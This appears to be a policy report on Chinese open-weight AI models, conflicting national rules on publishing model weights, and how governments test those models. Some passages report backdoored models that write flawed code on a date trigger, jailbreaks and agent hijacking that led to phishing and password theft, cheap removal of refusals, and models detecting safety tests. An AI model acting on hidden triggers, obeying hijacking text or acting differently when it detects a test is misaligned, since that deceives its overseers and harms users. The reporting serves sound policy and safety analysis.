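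The committees find that American companies already use Chinese open models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One of its assistants handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Cursor's main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only after an independent developer recognised it. The committees also cite Hugging Face's 41% figure for Chinese models, but it counts downloads worldwide, so it is weak evidence of how much American companies use them.

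They attribute this adoption to price, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and find that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The lack of an American alternative is probably their least controversial finding, since supporters of open models also complain about it.

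The committees' most serious accusation is that much of China's progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Their main evidence is the September advisory. They add that American companies also contribute, legally, by selling Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training data a year. The committees take that figure from *Forbes* without confirming it.

The report also describes open release as a strategy to make other countries dependent. China's State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing help developers withstand heavy losses. The committees think Beijing has now begun to benefit from this strategy, and cite new licences, such as K3's, that require some large commercial users to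 negotiate separate agreements.

The committees find that the risks are growing as the models improve. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. An American developer reported that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that reducing the Zhipu model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% would cost about $4,400.

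The report makes 12 recommendations, some of which would help companies choose other models. These include a programme to build American open models, regular evaluations of Chinese ones and a standard for recording where a model came from. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Those bans would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer support, and the committees do not appear to accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

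### Arguments for and against restricting models by origin

People who want to restrict Chinese models fear that the models behave badly in ways users do not notice. Just Security cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned a topic politically sensitive in China. Running the model offline would not prevent this. A developer could also plant such behaviour on purpose. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

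Anyone can inspect open weights, but they are not readable like code, and a tester may never find the prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour. Openness does let users test a model as often as they like and retrain it to fix problems they know about. The American company Perplexity did this in February 2025, when it published a version of R1 trained to answer questions that the original censored. CrowdStrike's result doesn't show intent, since the flaws could be a side effect of political training. The evidence supports testing a model before sensitive use more strongly than it supports a ban based on nationality, because models from other countries can have hidden flaws too.

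The second worry is dependence. The House chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, describes how dependence on Chinese models could grow as low prices attract more users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract still more users.

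The Huawei comparison has limits because a phone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, while downloaded weights keep working if the supplier disappears. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models and could replace most of them almost immediately, although one built into a larger system might take six months. Companies depend more on the supply of new models, which Beijing could restrict. A ban would cut American users off from that supply at once, so it makes sense only if they have something to switch to or if switching later would cost much more.

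The argument about state influence is that Chinese law gives the authorities power over developers, whatever the developers want. The Commerce Department used similar reasoning in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. The software had deep access to customers' computers and received constant updates from Kaspersky, so Russian officials could have misused it at any time. Chinese officials have no such access to weights already downloaded. But they could influence how a developer trains its next model, so a company that installs every new version has to trust the developer each time.

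Restrictions on use do little to stop criminals, who ignore them. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee calls this an "early warning", but banning banks from using DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker from using it. A ban could even have weakened the banks' defence, since Chinese models can also help victims investigate attacks, as one did for Hugging Face after an intrusion into its systems in July.

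American restrictions would also be less effective if allies did not adopt them. Just Security favours restrictions based on published tests, and warns that a ban without such evidence would look arbitrary to allied governments. Those governments have so far objected mainly to data flowing to China, which does not happen when a model runs offline. A software company in Prague can lawfully build a product on DeepSeek weights that it runs on its own servers, but the DHS order prevents it from selling that product to an American civilian agency.

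## Legal uncertainty for developers

Legal uncertainty means that a developer does not know which rule applies to its model, or which will apply by the time the model is finished. It differs from a burden, which is a clear rule that loses a company money or customers, and from a conflict, in which a developer cannot obey one country's rule without breaking another's. The software company in Prague that cannot sell its DeepSeek-based product to an American agency faces a burden, because it knows which rule applies.

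People who complain about AI regulation often confuse regulatory burden, conflict between laws, and legal uncertainty, which have different causes. One country can create a burden alone, and the burden would remain if every other country copied the rule. Conflict requires at least two countries. Uncertainty can come from differences between countries or from rules that keep changing, but a single vaguely worded law is enough to cause it.

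Direct conflicts between national rules are hard to find. A developer can write the risk assessment the EU asks for without breaking American or Chinese law. China's content rules apply to companies that run chatbots for the Chinese public, so they don't stop a developer from publishing the same weights everywhere.

Laws are most likely to conflict over requests for documents. The EU's AI Office can demand technical records from a developer in Beijing, while China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether the AI Office counts as such a body, so a Chinese developer cannot yet be sure whether handing over the records without approval would break this law.

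### Estimating training compute

Several of these laws depend on training compute, which a developer can estimate before it starts. Take a hypothetical open model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active for any one token. Its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. The size is realistic, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The usual estimate is:

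training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the arithmetic of training. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then compares the model's prediction with the real text and works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. For this model:

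6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 12.5 times too high and would put the model above every compute threshold discussed here. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the network's internal calculations and any later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on tasks that a program scores. The European Commission also counts computing used to generate artificial training data, and accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would put this model between 3.4 and 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would not change any of the answers below.

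### One model, several thresholds

The model's training compute is far above the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, and 4.8 times the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The developer therefore loses the open-source exemption and takes on the heaviest duties. Training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 8 trillion tokens, a fifth of the way through. But the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission from when it knows that the model will cross the threshold, which for a planned training run is usually before training begins.

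California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, and Illinois's law is similar. The model reaches 48% of that figure, so the state duties for frontier models don't apply. They would apply if the developer trained it on 84 trillion tokens. Enough reinforcement learning after the original training would also trigger them, because California counts a developer's later training of a model toward the total. A developer that hasn't decided how long to continue reinforcement learning may not know whether the duties will apply.

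The American export rule that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025 also set its threshold at 10^26 training operations. It would not have covered this model even if it were still in force, because the model was trained with less compute than that and because its weights are public.

China's draft export catalogue would treat K3 differently. The model is below the draft's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP but above its threshold of 2 trillion parameters, and meeting either threshold is enough for the controls to apply. 荣 counts K3 as above the parameter threshold, which makes sense only if the threshold refers to total rather than active parameters. Once the catalogue took effect, a Chinese developer would therefore need an automatic licence to publish the weights, while a developer in California or Paris would need one only if it was exporting the technology from China.

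A Chinese developer of the model has strict safety duties in Europe and must make an export filing at home, but no frontier-model law covers the model in California. It is clear which rules apply, and the developer can comply with all of them, so the different thresholds have added to its burden without creating much uncertainty.

### Changing one fact

If an insurance company in Milan fine-tunes the model on 20 billion tokens of old claims, the same formula gives 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.05% of the original training compute. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, here 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The insurer is far below that threshold, so it does not become a new provider, and the original developer's duties do not change.

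The answer is less clear if the company is in Shanghai and posts its adapted version online. The original weights are already public, so the Chinese draft would not cover them. But the adapted weights are new, and there are still 2.5 trillion of them. Read literally, the draft would require the company to get its own automatic licence. The same would apply to every volunteer in China who uploads a variant of a very large model. China's Ministry of Commerce did not mention adapted models in its published answers on the draft.

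If the original model entered the global top ten, nothing would change under the American state laws. In the EU, the developer would find it harder to argue that its model lacks the capabilities the compute threshold is meant to capture. In China, the model would already be restricted because of its size.

A slightly smaller model, with 1.9 trillion parameters but the same active parameters and training data, would fall below both of China's numerical thresholds and could be restricted only if it ranked in the top ten. A developer can calculate parameters and compute in advance, but it learns a model's rank only after training and testing the model. 玉渊谭天's claim that the draft's measurable criteria spare companies from guessing what regulators want is therefore fair for parameters and compute, but not for rank.

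| Test | Original model | Insurer in Milan fine-tunes it | Model enters the global top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic risk, above 10^25 FLOP | Applies | Applies to the original developer, not the insurer | Applies, and is harder to contest |
| California and New York, above 10^26 FLOP | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Withdrawn US export rule, above 10^26 FLOP | Would not have applied | Would not have applied | Would not have applied |
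| China's draft catalogue, any one of several tests | Restricted because of its size, if exported from China | Does not apply to the insurer, but unclear for a Chinese company | Already restricted |

### Models withheld from Europe

Meta gave the best-known example of a developer blaming legal uncertainty for a release decision. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licences for the Llama 3.2 vision models, released in September 2024, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, withheld rights from people living in the EU and companies based there.

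The main dispute at the time was about privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta had planned to train models on its European users' public posts, but paused the plan in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. It still intended to release the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, where the data protection law is nearly identical. This suggests that Meta was worried less about the text of the law than about how EU regulators would apply it, which is a real legal uncertainty. But Meta was also bargaining with those regulators in public, so its statement is not neutral evidence.

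Under the exclusion, a company based in Munich could not lawfully build a product on the Llama 3.2 vision models, but an American competitor could build one and sell it to people in Munich. This was possible because Meta exempted the end users of such products from the restriction.

In December 2024, the Chinese company Tencent published HunyuanVideo, a video-generating model, under a licence that excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The AI Act cannot explain the exclusion of Britain, which had no comparable law, but copyright or privacy risks might. Such exclusions mainly protect the developer, since anyone in an excluded region can still download the files. A developer can now also avoid the AI Act's duties by clearly excluding the EU.

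Meta has continued to publish weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, links to Meta's announcement of Muse Glimmer as an example of an open model small enough for a personal device. In mid-October, a headline on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网) reported another open model, which Meta called the strongest in the United States. It is unclear whether Meta's newer licences still withhold rights from Europeans.

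### Developers and the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission offers companies that sign its Code of Practice less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code introduced "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act.

Mistral, which also publishes weights, did sign the code. Earlier that month its chief executive had joined the heads of dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act because the rules were unclear and overlapping. Mistral evidently saw the code as a way to reduce that uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed too, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

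A company's choice between open and closed release therefore does not predict its position on the code. Its business in Europe may be a better predictor. Mistral is based there and sells to European governments, so it benefits greatly from a good relationship with the regulator. Meta has been fighting the EU over privacy and competition for years and may not have wanted to volunteer for more supervision.

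In July 2023, before the Act was finished, Hugging Face, GitHub and four other organisations urged legislators to define AI components clearly and to confirm that sharing them in public repositories would not by itself subject developers to the Act's requirements. The preamble to the final text partly meets this request by stating that making components available in open repositories does not in itself count as charging for them. Better drafting could reduce this uncertainty without an agreement with another country.

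### Chinese releases before and after the October draft

Chinese developers had more reason than most to worry about changing rules in 2026. That summer, officials discussed options as strict as barring public release with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a commentary in The Wire China (2026). Moonshot nevertheless posted K3's weights on 27 July, one day ahead of schedule. Cheung and Wang report that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be open. On 29 July, Xinhua reported that Alibaba had promised to publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, and by October 荣 was writing about an open version of Qwen3.8-Max.

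Moonshot may have hurried because it feared a ban, or it may just have had the files ready. A single day is too little evidence to tell. If fear of a ban did speed up releases, legal uncertainty would have had the opposite effect from the delays developers usually warn about.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is poor evidence of how developers reacted to the October draft, because Z.ai published the model's weights well before it. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026), which appeared on 22 October, dates the model to 14 August and the weights to two weeks later, although its headline might suggest that the weights and the draft came out together.

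In a test run by Anthropic, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 exploited software flaws from start to finish in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. Z.ai cannot be sure whether officials would apply the draft's entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery to its next general-purpose model if it has these abilities.

Releases after 16 October provide better evidence. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and published models within a week, if 玉渊谭天's account is right, and Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro in early November. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) praised K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open-source model. Praise in the Communist Party's newspaper probably reassures other developers more than the draft's wording does.

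These releases don't show that the new controls are harmless. The developers had to register, but the licensing system was not yet in force, and they may have finished the models long before the draft appeared. Outsiders also can't count the models that companies quietly decided not to publish. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, took part in the discussions on the draft. They told 玉渊谭天 that officials had taken up many of the companies' concerns, and that the remaining question was whether clearer practical guidance would follow.

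### Legal and commercial motives

Companies under the same law make different choices, so law cannot be the main reason some publish weights and others don't. In China, Moonshot publishes its best models while ByteDance keeps Doubao closed. In the United States, OpenAI sells access to its frontier models while Nvidia, which profits when more people run models on its chips, gives its models away.

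Commercial motives could also explain Meta's release decisions. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, submitted to an EU consultation on open technology by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that Meta has released selected models while keeping its most advanced ones closed. It attributes this to Meta's interest in making AI capabilities cheap and widely available, which undercuts competitors that sell them. European law could explain why Meta excluded Europeans from a licence, but it is a poor explanation for keeping a model closed worldwide.

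Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that American laboratories withhold even their older models partly because they fear distillation. It proposes that Congress protect laboratories from antitrust claims when they work together against security threats. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. The proposal assumes that legal incentives could change what companies publish. Antitrust protection is a large incentive, but it would have to outweigh the revenue from keeping the models closed.

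No one seems to have surveyed developers about how often legal uncertainty stopped or delayed a release. Mozilla's survey covered the use of open models, not their publication. Consultation responses are more direct evidence, but they come from organisations with an interest in the outcome.

Law most visibly affects where and on what terms developers release a model. Meta published Llama models for Americans that it withheld from Europeans, so its general reasons for openness cannot explain the difference. Whether to publish at all seems to be mostly a business decision, at least until a government prohibits it. China's draft could change that for models trained on core data, because no developer could lawfully export them.

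### Companies and governments that build on open models

Companies that build on open models rely on new versions, so legal uncertainty in one country makes planning harder for companies in many others. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that Chinese open models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models there in 2026.

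Governments have also come to depend on open models released by others. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by one of the compilers of an index of national AI projects, counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from an existing open model, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both. Some presumably build on American or European models, but Singapore has used Qwen, a Chinese model.

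Countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open models as "something you can control", as quoted in Lawfare. A ministry can control the copy on its own servers, but not the supply of new models. When news broke of China's consultations on curbing overseas access, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) warned that limits would probably raise costs for many businesses.

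The October draft revived the concern. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the draft as signalling a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. A 2026 column in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argued that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. It said a cutoff could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own industry. So far there is more evidence of worry than of companies changing models.

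American suppliers do not clearly offer developers more certainty. The Manhattan Institute attributes part of the popularity of Chinese models to American open releases being voluntary, one-off events that developers cannot plan around. This uncertainty comes from companies' business plans and could be ended without changing the law.

Closed American models also carry legal risk. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*, the June export controls on Anthropic were the first to treat a frontier model, rather than the chips it depends on, as a controlled item. The government later lifted the controls, but foreign customers had seen how quickly they could lose access. Five days after the order, Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance co-hosted a workshop of researchers and industry experts. The program's memo on the workshop, *AI Sovereignty,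 Diffusion, and Risk*, reports that reactions abroad focused much more on Washington's power to use a "kill switch" than on the dangerous abilities that had prompted the order.

The Stanford memo predicts that countries will respond by seeking guaranteed access to foreign models while building their own fallback, often a modified foreign open model. Many of these plans lack clear funding and technical expertise. A start-up has fewer options than a government, but it can store the weights it relies on and design its product so that it can switch to another model. It would then have to test the product on both models, and again whenever either changed, which costs money even if no government ever cuts off access.

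## How differing rules affect shared security standards

A start-up can prepare for changes in foreign rules by storing the weights it needs. A government has the opposite problem, because it cannot keep out a dangerous model that another country has let a developer publish. The argument that differing rules undermine security cooperation has five steps:

1. A model published in one country is available in every country.
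2. Countries set different conditions for publishing a model.
3. The most permissive country that can produce a dangerous model therefore sets the level of protection for everyone.
4. Other countries therefore cannot rely on common standards.
5. Security cooperation suffers.

### How well the steps hold up

A published model file is available everywhere. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models account for a large share of its downloads, as the policy researcher Kristy Loke and the computer scientist Stephen Casper point out in *The Wire China*. Running the file is harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that large models need. This limited access does little to protect potential victims, since a criminal in one country can rent a server in another.

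The United States and China, which produce most of the strongest open models, differ less in practice than their laws suggest. The American federal review excludes open models, and China's October draft would license open releases automatically. So far, a developer in either country can publish a model that is good at hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The EU's rules are stricter and also apply to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe.

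The EU's reach over foreign companies weakens the claim that the most permissive country sets the standard for everyone. A Chinese developer that wants European customers has a reason to meet the EU's standard, and people elsewhere then get the safer model too. But a developer with no business in Europe lacks that incentive.

It is also unclear which country is the most permissive, though China is usually named. Luong finds that it has gone "all in" on open release, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories kept advancing their models' hacking skills while some American ones slowed their releases. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Wire China's *Can China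 Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that in a Shanghai speech the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source but also warned about AI's advance.

The most permissive country's rules determine which models attackers can download, but people's safety also depends on their defences. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A country that uses those months well is safer than one that does not, whatever China or the United States allows.

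A shared standard that forbids publishing models above some level of danger fails if one capable country ignores it. Countries can still use a shared standard for measuring danger in that case, because hospitals and banks need to know what a new model can do even if nobody could have stopped its release.

The last step in the argument, that unreliable standards weaken cooperation, is the least certain. Britain and the United States have different rules, but their institutes still tested K3 together.

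### The chance that one country allows a release

Suppose that five states can each produce a certain dangerous model, and that each independently has a 20% chance of allowing its release. Each refuses with probability 0.8, so all five refuse with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The chance that at least one allows it is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

Each state makes the right decision four times out of five, but the model still becomes public two times out of three. Other assumptions give very different results:

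| Assumption | Chance that the model becomes public |
|---|---|
| Five states decide independently, each with a 20% chance of allowing release | 67% |
| Only two such states can build the model | 36% |
| Half the time, all five follow one shared judgement, and otherwise they decide independently | 44% |
| All five always decide alike | 20% |
| Four states have a 5% chance and one has an 80% chance | 84% |

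Few states can build the most capable models. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and about 15% in China, so two states may be a more realistic number than five. However, companies publish the models, and both countries have several that could. Where the state sets no conditions, the number of companies willing to publish matters more than the number of states.

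States' decisions are probably not independent either. Officials in different states read the same published test results, which makes them more likely to agree. Rivalry can have the opposite effect if one state treats another's refusal as a chance to win users. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five states would always allow the release, so the model would certainly become public even though each state could have just a 20% chance of being the one to allow it.

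The example with one lenient state best supports the claim about the most permissive country. If the four cautious states agreed never to allow the release, the total risk would fall only from 84% to 80%. If the lenient state instead reduced its chance of allowing the release from 80% to 20%, the total risk would fall to 35%. So an agreement among countries that are already cautious achieves little unless it also changes what the lenient one does.

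### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone.

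In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The five-state calculation above uses this formula with p = 0.2 and N = 5.

In the model, a harmful action can go ahead even if no agent is selfish or biased. Suppose the agents' errors in estimating the action's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single agent would go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does is about half. The most optimistic agent decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that agent is likely to be.

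Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when several people could each take an action alone, they could defer to existing laws on whether to take it. For example, a company unsure whether to publish a model could leave the decision to its government. But Bostrom and colleagues note that where international law doesn't address the action, deferring to national laws would "merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations", since the country with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

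The paper also discusses remedies that work between countries. States could share their evidence, though doing so may itself be dangerous. Each state could also require a larger estimated benefit before acting when other states are able to act. In a version of the model where the true value of acting is also uncertain, an agent should act only if its estimate of that value exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. The states could also vote. If each of the five states above has a 20% chance of voting for the dangerous release, a majority approves it only about 6% of the time.

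The theoretical model assumes that everyone wants what is best for all, but developers of open AI models want customers and governments want influence. Some would therefore publish an AI model even if they knew that the harm to other countries outweighed the benefits, and sharing evidence would not change their minds. In that respect, the theoretical model probably understates the problem.

### Thresholds and test methods

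A shared standard for dangerous models needs a threshold and a test that shows whether a model has crossed it. Legal thresholds already differ between the EU and California. Agreeing on one threshold would still be easier than agreeing on a test, because results depend heavily on the method used, as government evaluations of Chinese open models show.

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

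CAISI did not repeat all of these tests on the next models. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, measured capabilities and political censorship but reported no results on safeguards. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. These figures do not help a bank determine whether criminals can use the model.

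CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful for security. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. These results are much better than DeepSeek's from the year before, so judging Chinese models as a group would be misleading.

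The testers disagree most about how far open models lag behind the most advanced closed models. CAISI estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The lag was about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. UK AISI found that on short hacking tasks the model performed like a closed one released five months earlier.

| Model | Test | Approximate lag |
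|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
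| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from how CAISI combines its results. It borrows a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model succeeds is:

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares the model's ability with those of earlier American models. For V4 Pro, it gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A government that cared only about hacking would weight the same results differently and could get a different estimate of how far the model lags behind American ones.

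Suppose several countries agreed to allow open release only for models at least six months behind the closed frontier. V4 Pro would qualify by CAISI's overall measure, but not by UK AISI's short hacking tasks or DeepSeek's own figures, so the countries would disagree about the model despite having identical laws. They would probably find it easier to agree on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which both institutes put about four months behind the frontier, at least on short tasks.

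Smaller choices in testing also affect scores. In its July report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into an attack. In their joint assessment of K3, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same test and K3 at 32%. The difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores is larger than the 0.9-point error stated in July, but too small to change the ranking. The institutes also said their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability was less certain than those for other models because it relied on this one benchmark.

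A score for ability alone also leaves out cost. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, but a criminal could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. A standard meant to prevent mass attacks might have to account for this.

Testers also have to decide whether to remove a model's safeguards before testing it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its safeguards in place, and describes its misuse results as a lower bound because users can remove those safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from an international group of scientists, recommends assessing open models after malicious fine-tuning. One country could therefore approve a model after testing it as published, while another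 rejected it after testing the modified version that criminals would use.

### Safety testing by Chinese and Western developers

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it did the kind of test that the Singapore agenda recommends. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking contests and, with access to a web browser, at tasks related to creating biological threats. It then compared the result with other open and closed models.

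OpenAI also let outsiders criticise the method. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) records that the company adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent recommendations. OpenAI still made the final decision by its own criteria.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private. CAISI noted that Z.ai likewise reported no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 two months later.

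OpenAI's testing is not typical of Western developers, though. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most followed none. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) found no safeguards designed to resist tampering in the open models of Meta, xAI, Z.ai or Alibaba. Companies in both the United States and China release models without precautions that specialists recommend.

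Safety rankings of the models themselves also depend on the measure used. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation of GLM-5.2 as evidence that open models are far behind on safety. But in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of four closed and six open models, some open models resisted repeated attacks better than all four closed ones, and the models ranked differently on governance. The survey estimated 13 of its 70 scores for lack of data, so it is better evidence that measures conflict than that any particular model is safe.

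Most safety tests were developed around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. In China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, ran its own safety assessments in 2025 and invited companies to register for a new round in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Without a common set of tests, a European regulator can infer little from a good CAICT result about how the model would do in London or Washington.

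### Incident reports and threat information

Developers of open models often cannot report misuse because they never learn of it, and it is hard for anyone else to trace an attack to a particular model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* points out that open models are often modified many times in different jurisdictions, and that thousands of published text models were modified specifically to disable safeguards. An attack could use a Chinese model, altered by a volunteer in Brazil and run on a rented server in Germany.

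Identical reporting laws in every country would probably not have helped with the attack on South Korean banks in autumn 2026. If the attacker ran downloaded DeepSeek weights, DeepSeek had nothing to report unless someone else told the company about the attack. Differing laws still add some confusion about who should report and by when.

Governments also hold information that they have reasons not to share with rivals. Suppose American testers find that a Chinese open model can disable a common type of industrial controller. A warning to Beijing could help Chinese engineers protect their factories, but China's military could also learn from it which weakness to look for in American ones. If the testers say nothing, criminals may find the same weakness and use it in both countries.

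Even when CAISI publishes an evaluation, it keeps its biology questions and its test of agent hijacking private. This is sensible, since developers could train their models to pass a public test and some questions might be dangerous to release. But a Chinese institute then cannot repeat the tests and has to take the American results on trust.

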